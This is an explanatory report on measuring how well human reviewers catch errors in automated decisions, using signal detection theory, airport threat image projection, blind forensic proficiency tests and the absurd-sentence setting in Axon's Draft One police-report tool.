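The best criterion depends on the base rate, meaning how common errors are, but people often give base rates too little weight, a tendency called base-rate neglect. In a standard example, a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 80% of cases and clears 90% of healthy people. Only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease, yet many people, including doctors, put the figure far higher. A reviewer at the benefits office with the same tendency would override too often on weak evidence.

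von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied how this tendency interacts with class imbalance, which occurs when some outcomes are underrepresented in an AI system's training data. They asked 46 people to decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, after telling them that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their minds. One model had learned from equal numbers of each disease. The other had learned from about 96,000 dengue cases and 11,000 cases of the other two diseases combined, and its advice favoured dengue.

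Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they didn't ignore its rarity altogether. But they chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers interpret as base-rate neglect. Advice from the unbalanced model then pushed people towards dengue. Its effect on the odds of choosing dengue over a cold was twice that of the balanced model's advice. As the trials went on, people using the unbalanced model chose dengue more often even in their first answers, before they saw the advice, while people using the balanced model chose it less often.

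The researchers also measured reliance on the AI in cases where exactly one of the two, the participant's first answer or the AI's advice, was right. (These reliance measures bear mainly on the difference between agreement and deference.)

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, AI right: took the correct advice | 55% | 12% |
| Participant right, AI wrong: kept the correct answer | 58% | 75% |

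The first row shows that the unbalanced model made people reluctant to accept advice of any kind. An evaluator who looked only at the second row might think it had made them better at resisting bad advice. In signal detection terms, the model's effect looks much more like a change of criterion than a gain in sensitivity, although von Felten and colleagues did not calculate *d′*.

The study doesn't show how reviewers behave when errors are rare. The imbalance was in the training data, while the researchers chose the test cases so that each model gave 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses, and an AI that is wrong half the time would deserve a lot of suspicion. The participants were also members of the public. The researchers acknowledge that anchoring on the AI's answer could explain some of the results they attribute to base-rate neglect.

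### Can reviewers detect unfairness?

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They count both as errors and argue that oversight can't reliably reduce the risks of AI unless people reliably detect errors. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect how well someone detects unfairness and how readily they report it. The theory, they argue, helps researchers study these two effects separately.

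The separation is useful because the remedy for a low *h* depends on its cause. If reviewers can't recognise errors, they may need training or better information. If they recognise errors but hesitate to act, the office might do more good by removing extra paperwork for overrides. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, divide the first problem into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether they interpret it correctly. A failure at any of these steps could explain a low *d′*.

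Langer and colleagues accept that detecting unfairness requires someone to choose a standard of fairness, and that choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office checks 1,000 refusals and overrides 60. Two experts may disagree about which of those overrides were correct if one considers a refusal unfair when the office pays other people with the same income, and the other considers it unfair when the refusal ignores the extra costs of a disability.

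| | Same income, same treatment | Allowance for disability costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair refusals | 50 | 100 |
| Unfair refusals overridden | 40 | 30 |
| Fair refusals overridden | 20 | 30 |
| *h* | 80% | 30% |
| *f* | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| *d′* | 2.87 | 1.31 |

The same 60 overrides make the reviewer look highly perceptive to one expert and mediocre to the other. The lower figure could mean that the reviewer struggles to recognise the costs of disability, or knows about them but doesn't think they should count. More data wouldn't resolve the disagreement. If an office has formally adopted a standard, *d′* can show how well reviewers apply it. Otherwise, an evaluator should calculate *d′* under each serious candidate standard and publish all the results.

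It may be unclear who has the authority to decide what counts as fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a company that sells software for selecting job candidates and sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own test of fairness. The paper asks whether an overseer at the employer would be bound by that interpretation of fairness, and concludes that an important part of the overseer's work has no stable correct outcome.

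Minimum selection rates are also hard for reviewers to check, because they describe many decisions at once. Suppose a system shortlists 20% of men and 10% of women with similar qualifications. Each rejection might be defensible on its own, and a reviewer couldn't see the pattern in any one file. A reviewer working case by case would have a *d′* near 0 for this kind of unfairness, however skilled or careful they were. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. This may be partly because single recommendations show so little sign of a discriminatory pattern.

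The theory could still apply if each case were a batch of decisions and the response were an alarm about the whole batch. Gaube and colleagues assign monitoring group fairness to this kind of longer-term oversight, which uses data on many decisions. But an office that checked its figures monthly would have only 12 cases a year, and perhaps none with a known answer. So extending the theory to unfairness works best where the standard is settled and a single file contains the evidence. Elsewhere people can use the theory to describe the problem, but they can measure little with it.

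### Few errors and awkward curves

Even with an agreed standard, the shortage of known errors makes estimates of *d′* imprecise. If reviewers at the benefits office caught six of the ten errors in a sample of 200 cases, their true *h* could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Their *d′* could then be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.3, even if the evaluator knew *f* exactly.

Small samples also produce rates of 0 or 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A common correction replaces 0 with 1/(2*n*) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. A reviewer who catches ten errors out of ten then gets an *h* of 95%, and one who catches 50 out of 50 gets 99%. If both have an *f* of 1.05%, their *d′* values are 3.95 and 4.63. The difference comes entirely from the number of errors in the test, so an evaluator should report the raw counts and the correction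 along with the result.

The two bell curves may also have different widths. Wrong recommendations could easily be more varied than right ones, since some errors are obvious and others are very hard to spot. If their curve is one and a half times as wide, the same reviewer might have a *d′* of 2.4 with a strict cutoff and 2.0 with a looser one, so the formula would show a change in skill when only the cutoff had moved. The evidence may not form two bell curves at all. *Fairness On The Ground*, which applies the theory to people who label posts as bullying or harassment, warns that the theory gives incorrect estimates when the evidence has three peaks.

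An evaluator can test these assumptions with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots *h* against *f* at many cutoffs. Reviewers can go through the cases once, rating how confident they are that each recommendation is wrong. The evaluator can then calculate what *h* and *f* would have been if reviewers had overridden every recommendation rated at or above each level of confidence. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong recommendation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both axes use *z* values, two bell curves of equal width produce a straight line with a slope of 1.

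Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, drew such curves for 62 people who looked for bombs in X-ray images of bags. Two straight lines fitted the ordinary curves better than the smooth arc the theory predicts, and the mismatch with the theory seemed larger after training. They suggest that people may either detect a threat or miss it, instead of weighing evidence on a continuous scale. A reviewer at the benefits office might likewise either notice the mismatched payslip or miss it.

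When nobody has collected confidence ratings, an evaluator can calculate *A′* as a rough stand-in for the area under the curve, using one pair of rates:

*A′* = 0.5 + [(*h* − *f*)(1 + *h* − *f*)]/[4*h*(1 − *f*)]

This version applies when *h* is at least as large as *f*. Group A's *A′* is 0.89 and Group B's is 0.5. Researchers often call *A′* "nonparametric" because calculating it doesn't require assuming bell curves, but Hofer and Schwaninger caution that the label is misleading and that *A′* is not fully independent of the criterion. For example, if Group A kept its *d′* of 2.56 but moved its criterion to 0, its *A′* would rise from 0.89 to 0.94. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using *A′* in addition to *d′*, which is sensible as long as nobody treats agreement between the two as proof that the assumptions hold.

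## What has airport screening learned from planting false threats?

Airports have tested their security staff with planted threats for decades. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether the screener watching the monitor notices them. The technique is called threat image projection, or TIP.

### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe a typical system at a European airport:

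1. The software picks an image from a library of about 1,000 X-rays of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items, and merges it with the X-ray of a real bag. At this airport it did so for 2.9% of bags.
2. The screener examines the combined image and presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item.
3. A message appears at once. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, list three: the screener found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm when the software had projected nothing.
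4. The software records a hit or a miss. After a hit, the screener examines the real bag again without the fake threat. If the screener raised an alarm and there was no fake threat, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives.

Screeners know that the system is testing them, but not which bags it will use.

The idea is older than airport X-ray machines. In 1959, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed using artificial signals to help people who monitor displays, such as radar operators, stay alert when real signals are rare. Factory inspectors have the same problem, since a good production line has few faults. They also may not hear about the faults they miss. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* followed inspectors of glass products for ten months. After twelve weeks, the inspectors began getting faster feedback on their performance,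 and the share of faults they missed fell by half. Other changes at the factory may have contributed.

TIP combines artificial signals with fast feedback. Fobes and McAnulty (1995) explained the reasoning in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was preparing to try TIP at Los Angeles airport. Because real bombs are so rare, screeners tend to miss them, and every miss makes bombs seem rarer still. Regular fake threats should interrupt this cycle. The FAA also wanted to use the results to monitor screeners. By 2000, manufacturers were preparing machines that would store each screener's responses so that officials could judge airport security teams, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

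A test that makes screeners more alert also changes the performance it is measuring. This matters little at an airport, because the fake threats never stop. It would matter more in an office that tested its reviewers for a month and then assumed they would perform as well for the rest of the year.

### How many planted threats make a reliable score?

TIP images differ greatly in difficulty. A screener who gets easy ones will score better than an equally good colleague, and the difference evens out only over many images. To find out how many, Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners from July 2015 to June 2019.

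Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in screeners' hit rates reflects real differences between them and 30% is chance. Nobody can observe a screener's true hit rate, so the researchers randomly divided each screener's results into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and measured how closely the two rates agreed across all the screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

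The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *R*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*R*₂ = *kR*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁]

In the first half-year, a score based on 93 projections had a predicted reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number of projections raises this to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes almost four times the original 93. The researchers confirmed that the formula behind these predictions matched their data for tests of up to 50 projections, so all three figures are extrapolations.

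| Reliability wanted | Projections needed, first half-year | Screeners who had fewer | Projections needed, eighth half-year | Screeners who had fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

Textbooks on testing recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. By these standards, the airport could have compared groups of screeners throughout the four years, but by the end it had too little data on most individuals to discipline them for poor results over half a year.

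The scores became less reliable because the screeners became harder to tell apart. In the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 projections were enough for a reliability of 0.7. The hit rate then rose further. When nearly everyone scores close to 100%, small differences in luck can decide who comes last. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

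A test's reliability describes how well it ranks people, which is different from how precisely it measures each person. A screener with an 80% chance of spotting each image will usually score between 72% and 88% on 100 images, no matter how much their colleagues differ from them.

### Do the scores predict who finds real weapons?

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fakes. Buser and colleagues checked for this by comparing TIP scores with results from covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. In almost 1,200 tests of about 470 screeners, the screeners found the item 79% of the time.

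Screeners with higher TIP hit rates did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would mean a chance of about 85% instead of 79%. An earlier study cited in the paper found a modest correlation (0.31) in one data set and none in another, so this is the best evidence so far that TIP measures something useful.

This result is weaker evidence that TIP can forecast performance, because the researchers averaged each screener's TIP results from the six months before and the six months after the covert test. The airport also discussed the outcome of every test with the screeners involved, so some may have looked harder at their monitors after failing one.

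The difficulty of the covert test also affected detection much more than the screener's score did. The odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, so a good team could look bad if its manager chose harder tests. The true gap could be smaller, because the airport's quality team reassessed the difficulty after each test, when it may have known the result.

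Covert test results are difficult to interpret on their own. In 2006, according to press reports, American screeners missed 75% of fake bombs in tests at Los Angeles airport and 60% at Chicago O'Hare. The Transportation Security Administration, which employs the screeners, replied that its testers invent better hiding places whenever screeners learn the old ones. Changing the tests is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means the failure rates can't show whether screeners are improving. If TIP's image library stays the same, results can be compared over time, but screeners may memorise the images.

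Covert tests are also easy to leak. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that screeners in Jackson, Mississippi, had received details of upcoming tests, including the testers' race and gender and where they would hide the items.

Airports still need covert tests because TIP covers only the X-ray monitor, while covert tests can also cover bag searches and pat-downs. Buser and colleagues add that a screener who meets threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. But covert tests are too expensive to run often enough to score individual screeners. Screeners in the study averaged 2.5 covert tests each over four years, compared with more than 1,000 projections.

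### What if a planted threat looks fake?

The average TIP hit rate at the airport was higher than the 79% in covert tests, which suggests that projected threats are easier to find than real ones. One likely reason is that some look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their airport. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

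The screeners judged that 24% of the images had visible artifacts. Usually the software had put the threat in an impossible place, such as through the heel of a shoe, or at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. They considered 26% to be unrealistic scenarios, for example because no terrorist would lay a gun on top of a small purse. In all, 34% of the images had at least one of these faults. The faults were more common when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than into a bag (8%), presumably because a full bag offers more plausible places for a weapon.

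Unrealistic threat images raise screeners' scores and hide differences between them. Suppose a third of the planted images are unrealistic, and two screeners each find 95% of those. If one finds 60% of the realistic threats and the other finds 80%, their overall scores will be about 72% and 85%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the screeners has shrunk from 20 points to 13. If the weaker screener were better at noticing artifacts, the ranking could even reverse.

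Riz à Porta and colleagues accept that TIP probably overestimates how many real threats screeners would find, but argue that it is still suitable for comparing screeners, partly because those with better TIP scores also do better in a certification test. The covert test results support this argument. But the realism study can't show how often artifacts reveal to screeners at work that a threat is fake. The raters knew that every image contained a fake threat and could ask the software to outline it, and when asked about the images in general, they called only 14% artificial. A busy screener may notice fewer artifacts than the raters did, or may react to some without noticing them.

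Another form of TIP avoids most of the artifacts by showing a complete X-ray of a specially prepared bag. Staff can check these images in advance and discard the unconvincing ones. But this form works only where screeners can't see the actual bags, as with checked luggage. Otherwise they would notice that the bag on the screen wasn't on the belt.

### Do planted threats help people find real ones?

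The FAA hoped that fake threats would make screeners better at finding real ones. Real threats are too rare at airports to test this directly, so the most detailed evidence comes from the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues. Planted Ts helped students find rare real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. Spreading the planted Ts through the work helped about as much as presenting them in a single block.

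Whether the benefit extends to other targets matters more in practice, since nobody can plant every kind of threat. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for two rare targets, a T and an O. When all 50 planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse was true when all 50 were Os. When the researchers planted both letters, the benefit for each grew with its share of the planted targets.

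A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. With planted targets, the students found 76% of the real ones, compared with 68% without. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often, but examined no more of the display before giving up. Planted targets therefore seem to have helped by teaching the students what to look for rather than by making them more thorough.

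The last experiment tested whether feedback was necessary. Eighty-one students looked for the two letters, and only some received feedback on the planted targets. Even students without feedback got better at finding the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets. Only students with feedback got better at finding the other letter, but their gain was small, and the difference between the groups' gains could be due to chance. Students with feedback found more targets overall, but their advantage was not reliably larger when there were planted targets than when there were none, and it may partly reflect differences between the groups. Becker and colleagues still reasonably recommend feedback, because someone who misses a planted target can't learn from it that such targets exist.

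Weapons are harder to classify than letters. The researchers chose target letters with no features in common, whereas two guns may look enough alike that practice with one helps with the other. They also suggest that planting a variety of weapons could prompt people to look for weapons in general, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that planting one kind of threat improves detection of that kind and does little for the rest. Planting could also draw attention away from other threats, although the students in these experiments didn't get reliably worse at finding the letter that wasn't planted.

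### Why record false alarms?

A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a perfect TIP score. Buser (2023) points out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that smaller differences in criterion can mislead too. Suppose two screeners both have a *d′* of 2. One finds 80% of threats and stops 12% of harmless bags, while the other finds 90% and stops 24%. An airport that required a hit rate of 85% would send the first for retraining and leave the second alone, even though their ability is the same.

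The choice of formula affects this comparison too. Buser argues that *d′* suits X-ray screening poorly, because the evidence varies more among bags with threats than among harmless ones. A better measure is

*d*ₐ = √[2/(1 + *s*²)] × [*z*(*h*) − *s* × *z*(*f*)]

where *s* is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for bags with threats. Several studies found that an *s* of about 0.6 fits X-ray screening. With that value, the first screener gets a *d*ₐ of 1.9 and the second gets 2.1, so the second looks slightly better after all.

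Either formula needs a false alarm rate, which airports have struggled to collect. Fobes and McAnulty noted in 1995 that their device recorded neither false alarms nor the number of bags, so they planned a separate test in which screeners would look for 25 bombs among 200 X-ray images. Two decades later, the system that Buser and colleagues studied gave only the total number of rejected bags that had no projected threat. Many of those rejections weren't false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for oversized liquids or laptops that passengers forgot to take out. To get a usable rate, an airport would have to record the reason for each rejection or show screeners prepared images of harmless bags.

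### Training and discipline

Airports act on the scores despite these gaps. EU rules require additional training for screeners whose TIP hit rate falls below a threshold, and at many airports they must then pass a test before they return to the X-ray monitor. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Small samples make such rules unfair. Suppose the threshold is 75% and a screener's true hit rate is 80%. The screener has about a 9% chance of falling below the threshold with 100 projections, and about a 20% chance with 20. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend pooling enough data before judging anyone and using a library of images that represents the items screeners need to find.

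Scores are safer to use for judging working conditions than for judging individual screeners, because data from many people can be combined. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, screeners worked for up to an hour, and their hit rate fell over time only when they had many images to examine per minute. Such a result can help an airport change its shifts.

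### From bags to decisions about people

A benefits office could adopt much of this. It could compare reviewers' scores on planted errors with their scores on an independent test, replace planted errors that everyone catches, and record how often reviewers override correct decisions as well as how often they catch errors. It would also need to plant many kinds of error, since practice with wrong income figures may not help reviewers notice a misapplied immigration rule.

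The office would find it harder to plant as many errors per reviewer. Projections appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the average screener saw 345 of them in six months, which implies about 12,000 bags. If each of the office's ten reviewers handles 1,000 cases, the same rate would provide only 29 planted errors each. On the airport's figures for the first half-year, 29 projections would give a reliability of about 0.42, too low to rank individual reviewers. Planting 100 errors per reviewer would make the scores reliable enough, but reviewers would then see two planted errors for every real one. The office would do better to pool the results. If reviewers caught 60% of the 290 planted errors between them, the true figure would probably be between 54% and 66%, allowing for chance alone.

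Some features of airport screening have no equivalent in casework. Everyone can agree on whether an object is a gun, but experts may disagree about whether a refusal was wrong. A gun also has a shape that shows up on a screen. An error in a benefits case may be something missing from the file, such as a disability that nobody asked about, and a reviewer cannot find it by reading the file.

Staff also search a suspicious bag immediately, so the screener soon learns whether the suspicion was justified, and a false alarm usually delays the passenger by a few minutes. A reviewer who wrongly overrides an automated decision to pay someone may leave that person without money for weeks and never learn of the mistake.

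Finally, the airport's machines had no automatic explosive detection, so screeners judged each bag without an algorithm's recommendation. Their scores measure how well people find threats on their own. Reviewers at the benefits office see a recommendation that is right 95% of the time, and they may miss an error they would have caught if they had read the file first.

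## How can known errors be planted in reviewers' work?

Airport software can paste a stored image of a gun into the X-ray of any bag, but a benefits office has to build a believable claim around each error it plants. It also has to make sure that no real person gains or loses money because of a test.

### Running the audit

The office should first define in writing the types of error it will plant. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that planted cases measure only how well reviewers detect the types planted. The definitions should be narrow enough that two people would build similar cases from them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model's checking of financial briefs with errors such as a figure from an old period, another company's figure and transposed digits. The benefits office might use last year's income, a partner's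 income counted twice, a misapplied immigration rule and a disability that the file mentions but the algorithm ignored.

Each case then needs an agreed answer. *Tampered ML* (2026), which planted flaws in designs for machine learning experiments, offers a good model. Its human checkers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one, or answered "unclear". They learned what the flaw was only after answering, and then judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. In a benefits office, this would remove planted errors that don't affect the decision, such as a wrong income figure that is still below the limit.

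Experts should check every planted case, because agreement on a small sample proves little. In *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes written by AI medical scribes, an independent clinician upheld all 12 findings in one sample, but the 95% interval for the share of findings that were genuine ran from 76% to 100%.

The office should also add correct cases that match the planted errors in length, type of claim and origin, so that it can measure false overrides. These cases can also expose badly made tests. If reviewers override them much more often than they override ordinary correct recommendations, something about the added files probably looks wrong.

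Test cases should arrive through the usual channels, a few at a time, with normal case numbers and matching entries in any database that reviewers consult, so that reviewers don't recognize them. The software should mark the test cases but hide the marking from reviewers. It should intercept each decision on a test case before it triggers a payment or a letter, and keep the case out of official statistics and the algorithm's training data. Reviewers sometimes phone an employer or write to a claimant, so the contact details in a test file should lead to the audit team.

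The office should set the scoring rules before the results arrive. It should record reasons as well as decisions, because a reviewer who refuses a claim over a missing signature has overridden the recommendation but may not have noticed the planted income error. It should count referrals to a supervisor separately.

At the debrief, the audit team should ask reviewers which cases they suspected were tests before telling them. The team should then show reviewers what they missed and let them dispute the answer key. If experts who don't know anyone's score agree that an answer was wrong, the team should drop that case from everyone's score.

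### Past errors, altered files and invented files

Past errors have the advantage that the algorithm really made them. But the office knows only about the errors that someone noticed, perhaps after an appeal, so a set of past errors leaves out those that everyone misses. It probably also includes too many wrongful refusals, since people seldom appeal against money they should not have received. Developers may have since fixed the faults that caused these errors, and a newer version of the algorithm may make different mistakes.

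Planting errors in real files preserves the messy detail of genuine claims. An auditor can change either the recommendation or a fact in the file. Reversing the recommendation is quick, but it can produce a mistake the algorithm would never make, such as refusing someone who plainly has no income. Changing a fact may create a contradiction elsewhere in the file, such as a payslip that no longer matches the bank statement, which could make the error too easy to find.

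Real files also contain errors of their own. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 mistakes planted in copies of research papers and counted only those in its detection rate. Existing errors can spoil the test when the decision is yes-or-no, because reversing a wrong decision makes it right. About 5% of the benefits office's recommendations are already wrong, so if an auditor reversed 50 without checking them, two or three of the planted "errors" would be right answers.

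Wholly invented files avoid using a claimant's data and let the auditor control every detail, but they are the hardest to make convincing and contain only errors the auditor thought of. An auditor can make both invented and altered files more realistic by running them through the current algorithm and keeping those it gets wrong. The errors are then ones the algorithm makes, although perhaps not in the usual proportions.

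The proportion of each type of error can greatly change the result. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) spread 100 planted errors evenly across categories, but acknowledges that some categories may be much more common in real papers. The AI systems it tested struggled with omissions, and there were seven errors that none of them found.

Suppose the benefits office plants 25 income errors and 25 immigration errors, and reviewers catch 20 of the first type and 10 of the second. Their overall *h* is 60%. If 90% of the algorithm's real errors involved income, the same reviewers would catch about 76% of them. If 90% involved immigration rules, they would catch about 44%. The office should therefore report each type separately. (Estimating the total number of real errors from planted ones takes further assumptions.)

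Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that could show whether planted errors are too easy. It was designed for software that one AI model writes and another checks, but it also works for human reviewers:

ratio = miss rate on the algorithm's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

If reviewers miss 60% of the algorithm's own errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 1.5, and the audit overstates how well they catch errors. To calculate this ratio, the office would first need experts to find a reasonable number of real errors. Even a rough ratio for the most common types of error would be a useful check, since nobody can judge how realistic a planted error is just by looking at it.

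### What can 50 planted errors show?

Catching 30 of 50 planted errors gives an *h* of 60%, but another 50 errors of the same kind would probably give a different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson 95% interval. With *n* planted errors and an observed capture rate of *h*, it is

[*h* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

| | Planted | Caught | *h* | 95% interval |
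|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Income errors | 25 | 20 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| Immigration errors | 25 | 10 | 40% | 23% to 59% |
| One of ten reviewers | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23% to 88% |

The office can be fairly confident that its reviewers are better at catching income errors than immigration errors, because the difference is so large. It can conclude almost nothing about individual reviewers. Even if all ten had a true *h* of 60%, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of them caught no more than one of their five errors, and a 55% chance that at least one caught all five. A manager could easily reprimand one reviewer and promote another when their results differed only by luck.

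Narrowing the interval for the whole office to five percentage points either side would take about 370 planted errors.

A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If reviewers missed 5% of errors, they would still have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row, so a perfect score on 60 errors doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 5%. When reviewers catch all *n* planted errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on their miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 catches without a miss. This approximation is too rough for very small samples. The exact calculation shows that a reviewer who catches five out of five could still have a miss rate of 45%.

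The false override rate is even harder to measure this way. If reviewers wrongly override one of 50 matched correct cases, the estimate of *f* is 2%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 10%. Across the office's 9,500 right recommendations, that is about 35 to 1,000 new mistakes. Gan and Gan calculate that, for reviewers who catch half the errors and have an *f* of 5%, a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases estimates *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 correct cases reduces it to 0.16. The office could estimate *f* better and more cheaply by having experts check the overrides in ordinary work.

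These intervals allow for chance but not for a poor choice of cases. They also assume that the results are independent. If all ten reviewers see the same five planted errors, the office gets 50 results but learns about only five errors, and one unusually hard case could lower everyone's score. Giving everyone the same cases does make it fairer to compare reviewers, provided they don't discuss the cases.

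### Blind tests in a forensic laboratory

Crime laboratories must test their analysts to stay accredited, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, warns that this knowledge can skew the results. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a public crime laboratory in Texas, therefore began adding mock cases to its analysts' ordinary work, starting with toxicology in September 2015 and adding firearms and controlled substances by December. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) reported that the programme covered five sections by November 2016, including forensic biology and fingerprints.

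The laboratory's quality division studies how each section receives evidence, makes samples with known answers, and submits them as if they came from real cases. The tests therefore cover the laboratory's procedures as well as the analyst's skill. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, the laboratory submitted 317 blind blood alcohol cases between September 2015 and July 2018. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol and 228 had one of five concentrations. The lowest was 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for driving in Texas, where a small error could put a result on the wrong side of the limit.

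From 2015 to 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples, and analysts completed 901. They recognised 51 as tests, about 6% of those completed. Some analysts may have had suspicions they didn't report. Still, the low rate suggests that test cases can pass as real ones, even though the laboratory had announced the programme in press releases.

The firearms results depend heavily on how inconclusive answers are scored. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners completed 51 blind cases involving 570 separate determinations, such as whether two bullets came from the same gun. The laboratory rated no results unsatisfactory. But of the comparisons where the bullets or cartridge cases were known to match or not to match, examiners called 40.3% inconclusive. An inconclusive answer is sometimes the right response to damaged evidence, and it is much less harmful than a false match, but it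 still means the examiner did not reach the known answer. A benefits office could produce a similarly flattering record by leaving referrals to a supervisor out of its scoring.

The 570 determinations contained no wrong answers, but the true share of cases with at least one wrong answer could be as high as 6%. This estimate counts each case once because many determinations came from the same case and probably shared an examiner and the same quality of evidence. Counting every determination separately may suggest an error rate below about 0.5%.

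*Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the programme as a breakthrough because it can produce error rates from ordinary casework. The article argues that without those rates, nobody can quantify how much weight forensic evidence deserves.

The method should transfer to benefits work, but the Houston results don't indicate how well reviewers would perform, because the examiners, like airport screeners, worked without an algorithm's recommendation. The laboratory also knows the right answer for certain when it fires a test bullet from a known gun.

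### Absurd sentences in police reports

Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, drafts police reports from body camera audio, and officers are supposed to correct each draft before submitting it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting that inserts obvious errors for officers to remove. Its examples include a spy network of trained squirrels and a convict who must walk the plank in a community pool. The errors appear after the officer inserts the draft into the report, and the software blocks submission until they are gone. An Axon representative told Police Magazine that the company wanted enough "friction points" to make officers take the process seriously.

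Few agencies seem to want the feature. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Police in Campbell, California, gave EFF, an American digital rights group, a settings screen with three other options selected. EFF also found that, on at least three occasions, a bug had let officers get around Draft One's safeguards against submitting unread reports.

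The setting also produces little evidence about the officers who do use it. The software blocks any report that still contains an inserted error, so submitted reports will contain none, however carelessly officers read them. A count of blocked attempts would be more informative, but the audit events listed in Axon's guide don't include one. Agencies can choose to keep the AI's original drafts, but these leave out the inserted errors.

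Even a proper record of catches would reveal little about how well officers review the facts. Anyone who skims the text can spot a sentence about a squirrel, because it is absurd on its own. To spot a plausible error, the officer has to compare the report with the recording or their own memory. EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" just to show that they are listening. The AI might interpret this as agreement or even a confession, and the resulting sentence would look normal.

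Signal detection theory shows how much detection rates could differ between absurd and plausible errors. Suppose an officer's cutoff is two standard deviations above the centre of the curve for accurate sentences. If absurd errors have a *d′* of 5 and plausible ones have a *d′* of 1, the officer will catch 99.9% of the absurd errors and only 16% of the plausible ones.

Real AI errors are occasionally as silly. The OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) describes how Draft One picked up the sound of a Disney film and wrote that an officer had become a frog. An officer who catches planted sentences about squirrels would probably catch this error too. But the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that planting one kind of target mostly helps people find that kind, so officers might learn to scan for absurd sentences. The inserted sentences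 work best as an attention check. Missing one is good evidence that the officer didn't read the passage, but catching one is weak evidence that they checked it.

### Objections to testing reviewers in secret

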